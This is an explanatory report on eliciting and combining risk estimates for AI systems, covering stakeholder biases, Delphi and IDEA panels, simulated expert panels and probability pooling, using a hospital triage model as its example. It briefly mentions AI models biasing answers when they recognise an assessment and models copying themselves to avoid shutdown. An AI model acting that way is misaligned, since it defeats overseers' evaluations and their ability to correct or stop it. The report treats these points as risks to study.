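Deployers often have to rely on what the vendor tells them. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested software that hundreds of US hospitals were using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the health-records company that made the software, had reported that it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it between 76% and 83% of the time. Across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, the researchers found that it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The software missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, while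 raising alerts during 18% of all stays.

Epic objected that hospitals are meant to tune the model before they use it. A different alert level would change the number of missed cases, but not how well the model ranks patients. The study covers one hospital and one product, but it describes a mistake that any deployer could make. If the hospital in the triage example got its 5% by adding a safety margin to the developer's 1%, any errors in the developer's figure carry over to the hospital's, and the board has less independent evidence than it appears to have.

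Staff can also get used to faults. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had eaten into some of the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Officials said they had a safety factor of three, because the damage reached only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The designers intended no crack, so the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

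Successful flights encouraged the officials to accept the damage, although 24 successes were weak evidence of safety. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 risk of disaster, the first 24 would all have succeeded 38% of the time. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. Similarly, if nurses in an emergency department caught 40 dangerous scores in a row, the hospital could take this as proof that its safeguard works or as 40 warnings about the model.

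Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, expect similar behaviour in organisations that use AI. A high risk rating may delay a project or require more spending, so the people who assign ratings have a reason to keep them low. They base this on research into accidents and decision-making, and have not measured it in AI projects. They propose replacing questions such as "How likely is bias?" with questions whose answers can be checked, such as "Has anyone tested for bias?"

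All this suggests that deployers will be too optimistic, but none of these researchers compared managers' estimates for an AI system with what later happened. Deployers may also be too pessimistic. A manager who will be blamed for an injury but get little credit for a shorter queue has a reason to overstate the risk.

### Affected people

Laypeople judge risk by more than the number of deaths. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised psychometric surveys, in which people rated hazards on many qualities. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused per year. When asked to estimate annual deaths, laypeople gave answers somewhat like the technical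 estimates, but their risk ratings depended more on other qualities.

Dread was the most important of these. People dreaded hazards that they could not control, that might kill many people at once, or that harmed some for the benefit of others. They also tended to worry about hazards that were new, invisible or slow to take effect. A triage model is new to most patients, who can't see their score and have no say in whether the hospital uses it.

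Slovic argued that these concerns are often legitimate and that laypeople have a richer idea of risk than experts do. Someone who objects more to a risk that others impose than to one she chose is expressing a value, and injury counts can't show that she is wrong. For the same reason, a hospital can't dismiss patients' dread of the triage model as ignorance.

This defence applies to how much risk people will accept, but not to their estimates of probability. Being unable to control a hazard does not in itself make injury more likely. If the patient panel said 20% because the idea of a machine ranking them is alarming, it let a value judgment affect its answer to a factual question. The board could ask the panel separately how likely an injury is and how much risk it would accept, so that dread can affect the second answer without inflating the first.

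Strong feelings can also make people almost insensitive to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the typical answers were $1 and $18. Dread of shocks could justify paying a lot in both cases, but it hardly explains why people would pay only $3 more to avoid a nearly certain shock than an unlikely one.

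The toxicology surveys found a similar problem outside the laboratory. Neil and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of a national US sample recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical does not make a person likely to get cancer later. The public tended to make the factual error of treating even a small dose as almost certain harm. But the 30% of the public who did not agree that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10 million is too small to worry about may only have been expressing a strict standard.

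Laypeople also found animal tests more convincing when the results were alarming. Among the Canadian public, 60% agreed that animals' reactions reliably predict those of humans, but 82% agreed that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans. The toxicologists were less likely to agree with the second statement than with the first.

Memory also causes errors, because people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated less dramatic ones, such as diabetes. Participants judged accidents to be about as deadly as diseases, which killed around 15 times as many people.

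Availability can also make people too optimistic, because a danger seems unlikely when they can't recall an example of it. This could be one reason the public gave a lower probability than experts did for a very deadly or costly AI accident. Patients who have never heard of a triage error may not think of the possibility, while those who have may overestimate how often it happens.

Affected people also differ among themselves. In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz surveyed about 1,500 US adults and found that white men rated hazards as less risky than white women and people of other races did. Researchers have since called this the white male effect. The difference came mostly from about 30% of the white men, who gave extremely low ratings. These men had more education, higher incomes and more trust in institutions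 than the other respondents.

Ignorance of science does not seem to explain the gap between men and women. Among the British toxicologists, women were more likely than men to rate 27 of 29 hazards as a moderate or high risk. The question was about the average exposed citizen, so differences in the toxicologists' own exposure should not have mattered either. A rater's gender does not change how dangerous nuclear waste is to the average citizen, so some of these ratings must reflect something other than the evidence. The men's ratings are not necessarily correct just because they are lower. The men may trust institutions too much, or the women too little, and some may disagree about how bad a harm must be before they call it a high risk.

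### Risk specialists

People who work on preventing a danger may have chosen that work because they were already worried about it. Suppose half of all computer scientists estimate some AI risk at 2% and half at 8%, and the worried half are four times as likely to become safety researchers. The safety researchers' average will be 6.8%, compared with 5% for the whole profession. If the optimistic half are four times as likely to join a company that builds AI, the average there will be 3.2%. The two groups' averages then differ by more than a factor of two, even though everyone gave an honest estimate.

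After safety researchers enter the field, colleagues may reinforce their views. They also have a financial interest, because grants for preventing a danger depend on people believing in it. The large gap between safety researchers and industry staff in Field's survey fits this account, but it fits equally well with safety researchers having learned something from studying the subject longer. Only estimates from before they entered the field could tell these explanations apart.

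Specialists in a danger can be less alarmed by it than other people. For 36 of 38 hazards, the Canadian public was more likely than toxicologists to call the risk high. And Greenblatt and METR's staff, who study AI risks for a living, underestimated how much AI would speed up research at Anthropic.

The board can use this evidence to decide which questions to ask each party, but not how large a correction to make. For example, the evidence doesn't justify doubling the developer's 1% or halving the panel's 20%.

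| Role | Likely direction of error | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and sponsors | Too low | Feynman on the shuttle; Kraus and colleagues on toxicologists; Pham-Kanter on drug votes; Lundh and colleagues on sponsored studies; METR on Anthropic | Fairly strong in other industries, though selection may explain part of it; one company for AI |
| Deployers | Probably too low, or too high where managers fear blame | Arkes and Blumer on sunk costs; Wong and colleagues on a vendor's claims; Feynman on accepted faults | Moderate for each cause; no direct test of deployers' estimates for AI |
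| Affected people | Too high for vivid or dreaded harms, too low for unfamiliar ones | Lichtenstein and colleagues on causes of death; Neil and colleagues on chemical doses | Strong for some factual errors; dread and involuntariness are not errors when people set a threshold |
| Risk specialists | Possibly too high | Field's survey of AI experts; the logic of self-selection | Weak, with counterexamples among toxicologists and AI safety researchers |

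## Does structured discussion between experts bring their estimates together?

The hospital board can't reliably correct the developer's 1% or the patient panel's 20% itself, but it could show the parties each other's reasons and ask them to estimate again. Structured discussion of this kind usually narrows the range of estimates and makes the group's average somewhat more accurate. But estimates can also converge without getting closer to the truth, and they don't always converge. When forecasters argued about the largest AI risk for two months, neither side changed its estimate much.

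### How Delphi works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Rowe and Wright (2001) describe the classical version in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. A facilitator first asks the panellists separately which issues matter and turns their replies into a questionnaire. Each panellist answers it alone, giving numerical estimates. The facilitator then sends everyone the median answer and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. Panellists may revise their estimates, and those outside the quartiles may have to explain why they disagree with the majority. The rounds continue until the answers settle, and the average of the final answers becomes the group's judgment.

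Many organisers skip the open first round and write the questions themselves. For the triage model this could be a mistake, because patients would lose their chance to name harms that nobody else had thought of.

Norman Dalkey, one of the method's inventors, explained its design in *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969). He argued that anonymity weakens the influence of dominant people, since those who talk most don't necessarily know most. Controlled feedback keeps out "noise", his term for talk that serves the interests of individuals or the group instead of solving the problem. Taking an average at the end reduces the pressure to conform, because the exercise can finish without agreement.

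A nurse may hesitate to contradict the head of the department in a meeting about the triage model. She can disagree more easily on an anonymous form, though members of a small panel may still guess who wrote a comment about night shifts.

### Does it make estimates more accurate?

Dalkey tested the method on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They estimated facts they were unlikely to know, such as the number of telephones in Africa, and their answers to a single question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After feedback, the answers moved closer together. The group's median became more accurate more often than less accurate, but the improvement was small.

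In one experiment, face-to-face discussion helped less than showing people a summary of the group's answers. Twenty-three people answered 20 questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. The median improved on eight questions and got worse on four. The participants then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time. After the discussion, the median improved on nine questions and got worse on eight.

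Rowe and Wright also reviewed other researchers' experiments. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Only five of the 12 favourable studies found a clear improvement over successive rounds, while the other seven gave weaker or conditional support. Delphi did better than ordinary meetings in five comparisons and worse in one, with two ties. An earlier version of the review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

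Most of these experiments used students, who may have had little knowledge to share. In one study that Rowe and Wright describe, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own field and less accurate on other questions. The hospital board might therefore get better answers if it asked the developer about the model's error rate and nurses how often they overrule a score, instead of asking everyone every question.

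### Agreement without evidence

Panellists may move towards the median because it is the group's answer, rather than because an argument persuaded them. Harold Sackman argued in *Delphi Critique* that the Delphi method produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Panellists are anonymous, so they can't tell who belongs to the majority, but the feedback still shows them what the majority thinks.

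Some experiments support his concern. Groups that were asked to answer again without any feedback did at least as well as groups that had seen the average. Rowe and Wright then compared three conditions: no feedback, feedback of averages, and feedback of other people's reasons without the averages. People who read reasons changed their answers less than the others did, but their changes tended to be in the right direction, while the larger changes in the other two conditions did not.

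Rowe and Wright therefore recommend that facilitators circulate every panellist's reasons along with the average. They suggest five to 20 panellists with different kinds of knowledge, and usually about three rounds. They consider it a mistake to add rounds to force a consensus when panellists have fundamental reasons for disagreeing.

Close agreement is still some evidence of accuracy. In Dalkey's data, groups whose answers were closer together made smaller errors on average. But their errors were larger than the spread of their answers would suggest, so the members must have shared some mistakes. In the triage case, the developer, the hospital and the patients could all settle on 3% because they all relied on the developer's tests.

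### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi that lets panellists talk to each other while keeping the benefits of private answers. Each panellist investigates the question and makes a private estimate. The group then discusses everyone's estimates and reasons with a facilitator, and each panellist makes a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates into one.

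Each estimate has four parts. For the triage model, the board could ask:

1. Out of 100 hospitals like this one, what is the lowest plausible number in which the model would contribute to a serious injury within a year?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

A nurse might answer 2, 15, 5 and 80%. The fourth answer matters because a colleague could give the same range and be only 50% confident in it. The protocol's designers expected that letting participants choose their own level of confidence would cause less systematic error than asking for a range at a fixed level, such as 90%. People tend to stay too close to the first figure they mention, so asking for a best guess first can make the range too narrow. Participants estimate a number of hospitals instead of a percentage because,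 according to Rowe and Wright, people reason better about frequencies than about the probability of a single event.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour adding a discussion. Rowe and Wright looked at six comparisons between Delphi and an older technique in which people estimate privately, talk, and then estimate privately again. Two favoured the technique with discussion, one favoured Delphi, and three showed no notable difference. Discussion may be most useful when people need to ask what a question means, which they can't easily do on a form.

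### What 272 experts agreed on

In the MIT-led Delphi study, published in June 2026, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed every round. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Between rounds, they saw anonymous comments and charts of the panel's answers.

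For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Someone who expected substantial harm but couldn't rule out a catastrophe might put 60 points on "substantial" and five on "catastrophic". Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

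The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe for four of the most severe risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
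| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average reached at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five, including environmental harm and inequality, and did not fall below 5% for any risk.

Two experts who both gave a 20% chance of catastrophe may have had events differing greatly in severity in mind, because a loss of $100 billion and the death of a million people both count as catastrophic. The panellists were also specialists in AI risk, many of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts.

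The panel also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. Saeri and colleagues counted an answer as a consensus if at least 90% of responses were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. For most risks, affected people received median ratings of 4 or 5 for vulnerability but 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI usually received 3 or 4 for vulnerability and 4 or 5 for responsibility.

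The experts agreed much more about extreme cases than moderate ones. They reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The scoring rule probably explains part of this difference. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half the panel must have answered 5, which is close to the 60% required for consensus. But the median can be 3 even if few people chose 3.

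The rule did not apply to severity, where the experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Their typical expectations clustered around "substantial" harm, but they gave very different probabilities for a catastrophe. An average can hide such a split, because it is 20% both when everyone says 20% and when a fifth of the panel says 60% and the rest say 10%. Disagreement was especially wide for risks without historical precedents, such as AI systems pursuing goals their developers never intended.

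Saeri and colleagues think disagreement about vulnerability is mostly factual, so better evidence could reduce it. They think disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values. For example, whether a company that supplies computing power should answer for what others do with it depends on how one thinks about blame.

The experts also differed in their priorities. When Saeri and colleagues asked them each to choose the three risks that worried them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 26.8% of the lists, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had chosen at random. Overreliance on AI, the risk most relevant to a nurse with a triage score, ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity.

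Members of the panel in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The panel included risk practitioners from financial services and other large companies, so it heard from some deployers. But it had no places for patients, job applicants or others who know an AI system from living with its decisions. The panel therefore judged affected people to be among the most vulnerable without including them as a group. It was also 68% male, and 79% of its members came from Europe or North America.

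### Nine experts on ransomware

A narrower question makes it easier to see what experts disagree about. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study from the French non-profit SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI would add to the damage from ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

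Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, say they rely on expert estimates because there is little data on harm that AI has directly caused. They calculate the expected damage for a year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in that year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In the ransomware study, each expert made about 50 estimates of such factors per round, covering AI models able to solve increasingly difficult hacking tasks. The experts discussed their first answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters.

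The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the hacking tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect the scales, because only probabilities are capped at 100%. The hospital board could see the same pattern if it asked how many patients the model would rank too low and how likely a nurse was to notice each error.

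Some experts were confident even when their answers were far from the group's. Murray and colleagues measured whether each expert gave wider ranges on questions where their answer was further from the average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert but 0.08 for another. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value, apparently because they had overlooked it. A facilitator who noticed this could have corrected the mistake without changing anyone's view of AI.

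The team also created five simulated experts by giving a language model descriptions of people with different cybersecurity skills. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Such differences grow when the factors are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each 60% lower, the total is about a sixteenth as large. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts', and nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

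### Panels of language models

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used language models for every role in a Delphi study, including the facilitator. They wanted to make elicitation cheap enough to repeat whenever the evidence changes. Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's study.

Lorenz and Fritz first tried questions with known answers, such as how well a particular AI agent had scored on a set of hacking tasks. For the two leading models they tested, estimates correlated with actual scores at 0.91 to 0.98. The correlation fell sharply when they withheld the names of the agents and tasks, which suggests that the models were using relevant knowledge. The models' stated ranges were less reliable and contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

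Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the ransomware study and found that one large disagreement came from the wording of a question. The question sheet said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The human experts estimated the payment from a victim who pays, while most of the simulated experts started from the average over all victims, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one model's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

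The simulated panels also show how easily discussion can produce agreement. Simulated experts running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 points after the facilitator's summary, although they had the same training and evidence from the start. Differences between models fell only from 4.8 to 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, not by how closely the panel agrees at the end.

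Human experts' estimates converge only partly. Lorenz and Fritz calculated that a measure of the spread among SaferAI's human experts fell by about a quarter between rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55. The result also depends on who is on the panel. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels answered the same questions about malware, and their averages differed by 16.6 percentage points. Even after a successful discussion, the hospital board would not know whether another equally qualified group would have settled on a different figure.

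Whether simulated experts should replace human ones remains unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom were keen to test the idea because few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. The report warns that using AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI systems is circular, especially if future models can recognise an assessment and bias their answers. Policymakers may also distrust such estimates even when they are accurate. Simulating patients would raise a further problem, because a patient's answer partly expresses what she is willing to accept.

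Jackson and colleagues also argue that risk assessors rely on expert opinion partly because tests of AI systems measure the wrong things. A realistic trial of the triage model might help the hospital more than another round of estimates.

### Two months of argument about extinction

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It gave the 22 participants far more time to persuade each other than a Delphi study would. The "concerned" group consisted of 11 specialists, and the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. For eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

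The concerned and sceptical groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion did not cause all of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk.

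Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main obstacle to agreement. The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. A useful crux had to have an answer by 2030 and be likely to shift someone's estimate for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI model had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

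The institute calculated that learning the answer would reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. A simplified example shows why the effect is so small. Suppose a concerned forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that METR will find these abilities. Her current estimate is 25%, which she would raise to 30% if METR found them and lower to 20% if it did not. A sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that METR will find them. His current estimate is 0.1%, which he would raise to 0.5% if it did and lower to zero if it did not.

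If METR finds the abilities, both forecasters become more worried and the gap between them grows from 24.9 points to 29.5. If it does not, the gap shrinks to 20. If the chance of a finding is 35%, the midpoint of their two forecasts, the expected gap is about 23 points. If they had agreed on that chance, the expected gap would not have shrunk, because neither could expect the answer to raise or lower their own estimate on average.

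The two groups also differed on what evidence would change their minds. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. These differences reflected broader views of the world. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

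The groups were closer on some points than on their headline estimates. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450.

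A large gap between estimates doesn't always lead to different decisions. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another wanted the same policy response to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying as to a 25% chance. People who disagree about the number can still agree on what to do if every estimate is above the level of risk they will accept.

### What discussion could do for the hospital

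Suppose the board runs the IDEA protocol on the triage model. The written reasons show that the developer and the patients were counting different injuries, so the facilitator defines which injuries count. The developer then learns how few nurses work at night, and the patients learn that nurses can overrule a score. In the second round, the developer estimates 3%, the hospital 5% and the patient panel 10% (all invented figures). The estimates change because discussion can remove disagreements caused by unclear wording, missing information and simple mistakes.

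The remaining gap might come from different beliefs about how often a busy nurse will notice a wrong score. Discussion can identify that question but can't answer it. The forecasters have to wait until 2030 for answers to most of their cruxes, but the hospital could test its question sooner. It could give nurses realistic practice cases, some with dangerously low scores, and count how many errors they catch under time pressure.

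No such test could determine how much risk patients should accept, although more discussion may help the others understand why patients want a stricter limit. The invented second-round estimates would not settle the decision either, because two are below the board's 6% limit and one is above it. The board would still have to choose how to combine them.

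## Which formula should turn several probabilities into one?

In the hospital example, the choice of formula alone can determine whether the triage model is deployed. The developer estimated the risk at 1%, the hospital at 5% and the patient panel at 20%, and the board won't deploy a system whose risk is above 6%. The ordinary average of the three estimates is 8.7%, so the board would reject the model. The geometric mean of the odds, which is just as defensible, gives a probability of 4.9%, so the board would accept it.

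### Four formulas

The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities. With estimates p₁, p₂ and p₃ and weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to one, the formula is:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

With equal weights, this is (1% + 5% + 20%) / 3, or 8.7%.

The logarithmic pool multiplies instead of adding. As Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define it, the group takes the weighted geometric average of the probabilities its members give to each possible outcome, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds o are p / (1 − p):

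pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × o₃^w₃

The three parties' odds are 1/99, 5/95 and 20/80, or about 0.010, 0.053 and 0.25. Their product is 0.000133, and its cube root is 0.051. Odds of 0.051 correspond to a probability of 0.051 / 1.051, or 4.9%.

The median is the middle estimate, and the maximum is the highest. The table also applies each formula to the invented estimates made after the discussion: 3% from the developer, 5% from the hospital and 10% from the panel.

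| Formula | Before discussion (1%, 5%, 20%) | After discussion (3%, 5%, 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Maximum | 20% | 10% |

The discussion brought the two pools much closer together, because the choice of formula matters less when the parties disagree less. But the linear pool is now exactly at the limit.

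Weights can matter as much as the formula. If the board gives the developer 60% of the weight, the hospital 30% and the patients 10%, the linear pool of the original estimates is 4.1%. If it swaps the developer's and patients' weights, the result is 13.6%. The board could try to base the weights on each party's record of accuracy, but without such a record, choosing the weights would amount to choosing the result.

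The formulas also differ in whose estimate has the most influence. In the equally weighted linear pool, the panel's 20% contributes 6.7 percentage points, so the result would be above the limit even if the developer and the hospital had both said zero. In the logarithmic pool, very low estimates have more influence. If the hospital and the panel both said 20%, the developer could bring the result below 6% by saying 0.4%, whereas the linear pool of those estimates would be 13.5%.

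With three parties, the median is always one party's own figure. Here it is the hospital's 5%, and it would stay at 5% even if the panel said 90%. Taking the maximum protects the most worried party, but the maximum tends to rise as the board asks more people, because each new person might give a higher figure.

According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, the linear pool is the most widely used pooling method in fields such as meteorology, economics and medical diagnosis. It often does better than more elaborate formulas, which tend to fit past data too closely. It also has a simple justification. If the board thinks one of the three parties has the right figure but has no idea which, the chance of an injury is a third of 1%, plus a third of 5%, plus a third of 20%, which is 8.7%.

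The logarithmic pool makes more sense as an average of the strength of evidence. The panel's odds are about 25 times the developer's, and the hospital's are about five times the developer's, so the hospital is close to halfway between the other two on a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic pool therefore ends up near the hospital's figure.

### What each pool preserves

The linear pool gives consistent answers when someone divides a question into parts. Suppose the board asks for the probability that the year's first serious injury is a missed stroke, and the probability that it is something else. The developer says 0.9% and 0.1%, the hospital 2.5% and 2.5%, and the panel 2% and 18%, so each party's total is the same as before. The linear pool gives 1.8% for a missed stroke and 6.9% for other injuries, which add up to the original 8.7%.

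The logarithmic pool gives 1.75% for each outcome, or 3.5% in total, compared with 4.9% for the undivided question. Splitting a harm into kinds, while keeping "no injury" as one outcome, can lower the pool's total for that harm but never raise it. A developer who wanted a lower figure could therefore propose a longer list of injuries.

Dietrich and List describe a theorem, due to McConway and to Aczél and Wagner, which shows that only linear pools meet two requirements when there are more than two possible outcomes. The group's probability for an event may depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and if all the members hold the same opinions, the group must hold them too. The weights must be the same for every event. Otherwise, a board that gave the developer more weight on software faults and the nurses more weight on staffing could end up with probabilities that don't add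 up to one.

The logarithmic pool is consistent in a different way, because new evidence has the same effect whether it arrives before or after the pooling. Suppose a trial of the triage model gives a mildly reassuring result, one that is two-thirds as likely if the model will contribute to an injury as if it won't. Anyone who accepts this should multiply their odds of an injury by two-thirds. If the three parties update first and the board then takes the linear pool, it gets 6.11%. If the board takes the linear pool first and then updates, it gets 5.95%. The board therefore rejects the model in one case and accepts it in the other, on the same evidence. The logarithmic pool gives 3.3% in either order.

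Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that, under certain technical conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only formula with this property. Dietrich and List point out that, without such conditions, some related formulas also have it, including ones whose weights depend on the opinions. They also explain that the property matters in practice because, if the order affects the result, someone who controls a piece of information can influence the group by choosing when to release it. In the example, a developer would get its model approved by holding back the trial result until after the pooling.

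*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that no formula that really combines opinions passes both the updating test and the division test. The linear pool fails the updating test, and the logarithmic pool fails the division test. A board that always copied the hospital's estimate would pass both, but it would ignore everyone else. In a separate paper, Genest showed that two appealing requirements can together lead to this kind of rule.

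Lindley doubted that these failures matter much, and so did Genest himself in a paper with Zidek. They argued that a pooled probability isn't any one person's belief, so it need not behave like one. This reply is reasonable if the board only wants a fair summary of what the parties think, but less convincing if the board will treat the figure as its own belief and update it whenever a new trial comes out.

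Neither pool reliably preserves the belief that two events are independent. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance of a dangerous score on a given night and a 10% chance that the nurse on duty would miss one. The patient panel says 50% for each, and both groups consider the two events independent. The chance of both events is then 1% according to the developer and 25% according to the panel, which averages to 13%. But if the board averages the estimates for each event first, it gets 30% for each and 9% for both. The order can matter in any model that multiplies steps together. Barrett and colleagues' *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does this for cyberattacks. Dietrich and List doubt that a group should preserve every belief that events are independent, because some events appear independent only by accident. The board should still decide,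 before it sees the estimates, whether to pool the parts or the totals.

Dietrich and List conclude that the right formula depends on what the group wants. They think a group can defend the linear pool as a fair procedure, but not as the best use of the evidence. If everyone has the same information but interprets it differently, they favour the logarithmic pool. If each person has separate information, they favour multiplying the evidence together, which can give a probability higher or lower than every individual estimate.

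### Pushing the result away from 50%

An average can be too moderate when people have different evidence that points the same way. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads and estimate a two-thirds chance of heads on the next flip. If they saw the same flip, their combined estimate should also be two-thirds. But if they saw different flips, they have seen two heads between them, and the estimate should rise to three-quarters. Either pool would give two-thirds in both cases.

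Forecasters correct for this by extremising, which means pushing the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use a formula that amounts to raising the odds to a power a:

extremised odds = (pooled odds)^a

Raising the odds to an exponent above 1 moves the result away from 50%. The coin example needs an exponent of about 1.6, which turns odds of 2 into odds of 3. In the hospital example, an exponent of 1.5 lowers the logarithmic pool's odds from 0.051 to 0.0115, and so the probability from 4.9% to 1.1%.

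Baron and colleagues give two reasons for extremising. One is that errors near the end of the scale are lopsided. If the best available estimate is 99%, a person can err upwards by only one point but downwards by many, so the average comes out too low. Taking the median avoids this problem, and averaging the log odds, as the logarithmic pool does, arguably does too.

The other reason applies to all of these averages. Sensible forecasters know they are missing some of the evidence, so they keep their estimates closer to 50% than their own evidence would suggest. A group whose members have different evidence is missing less, so it can be more confident than its average member. When Baron and colleagues studied forecasts of international events, extremising improved accuracy. In later work they also found cases where the best exponent was below 1, presumably because the forecasters were already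 overconfident.

Extremising makes sense only to the extent that the judges have different information. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average forecast of a close-knit team needs little extremising, while the average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), teams of superforecasters often need almost none, because their members share most of their information. Similarly, after a hospital runs a structured discussion in which the developer, the staff and the patients tell each other their reasons, the board has much less reason to extremise than it had before.

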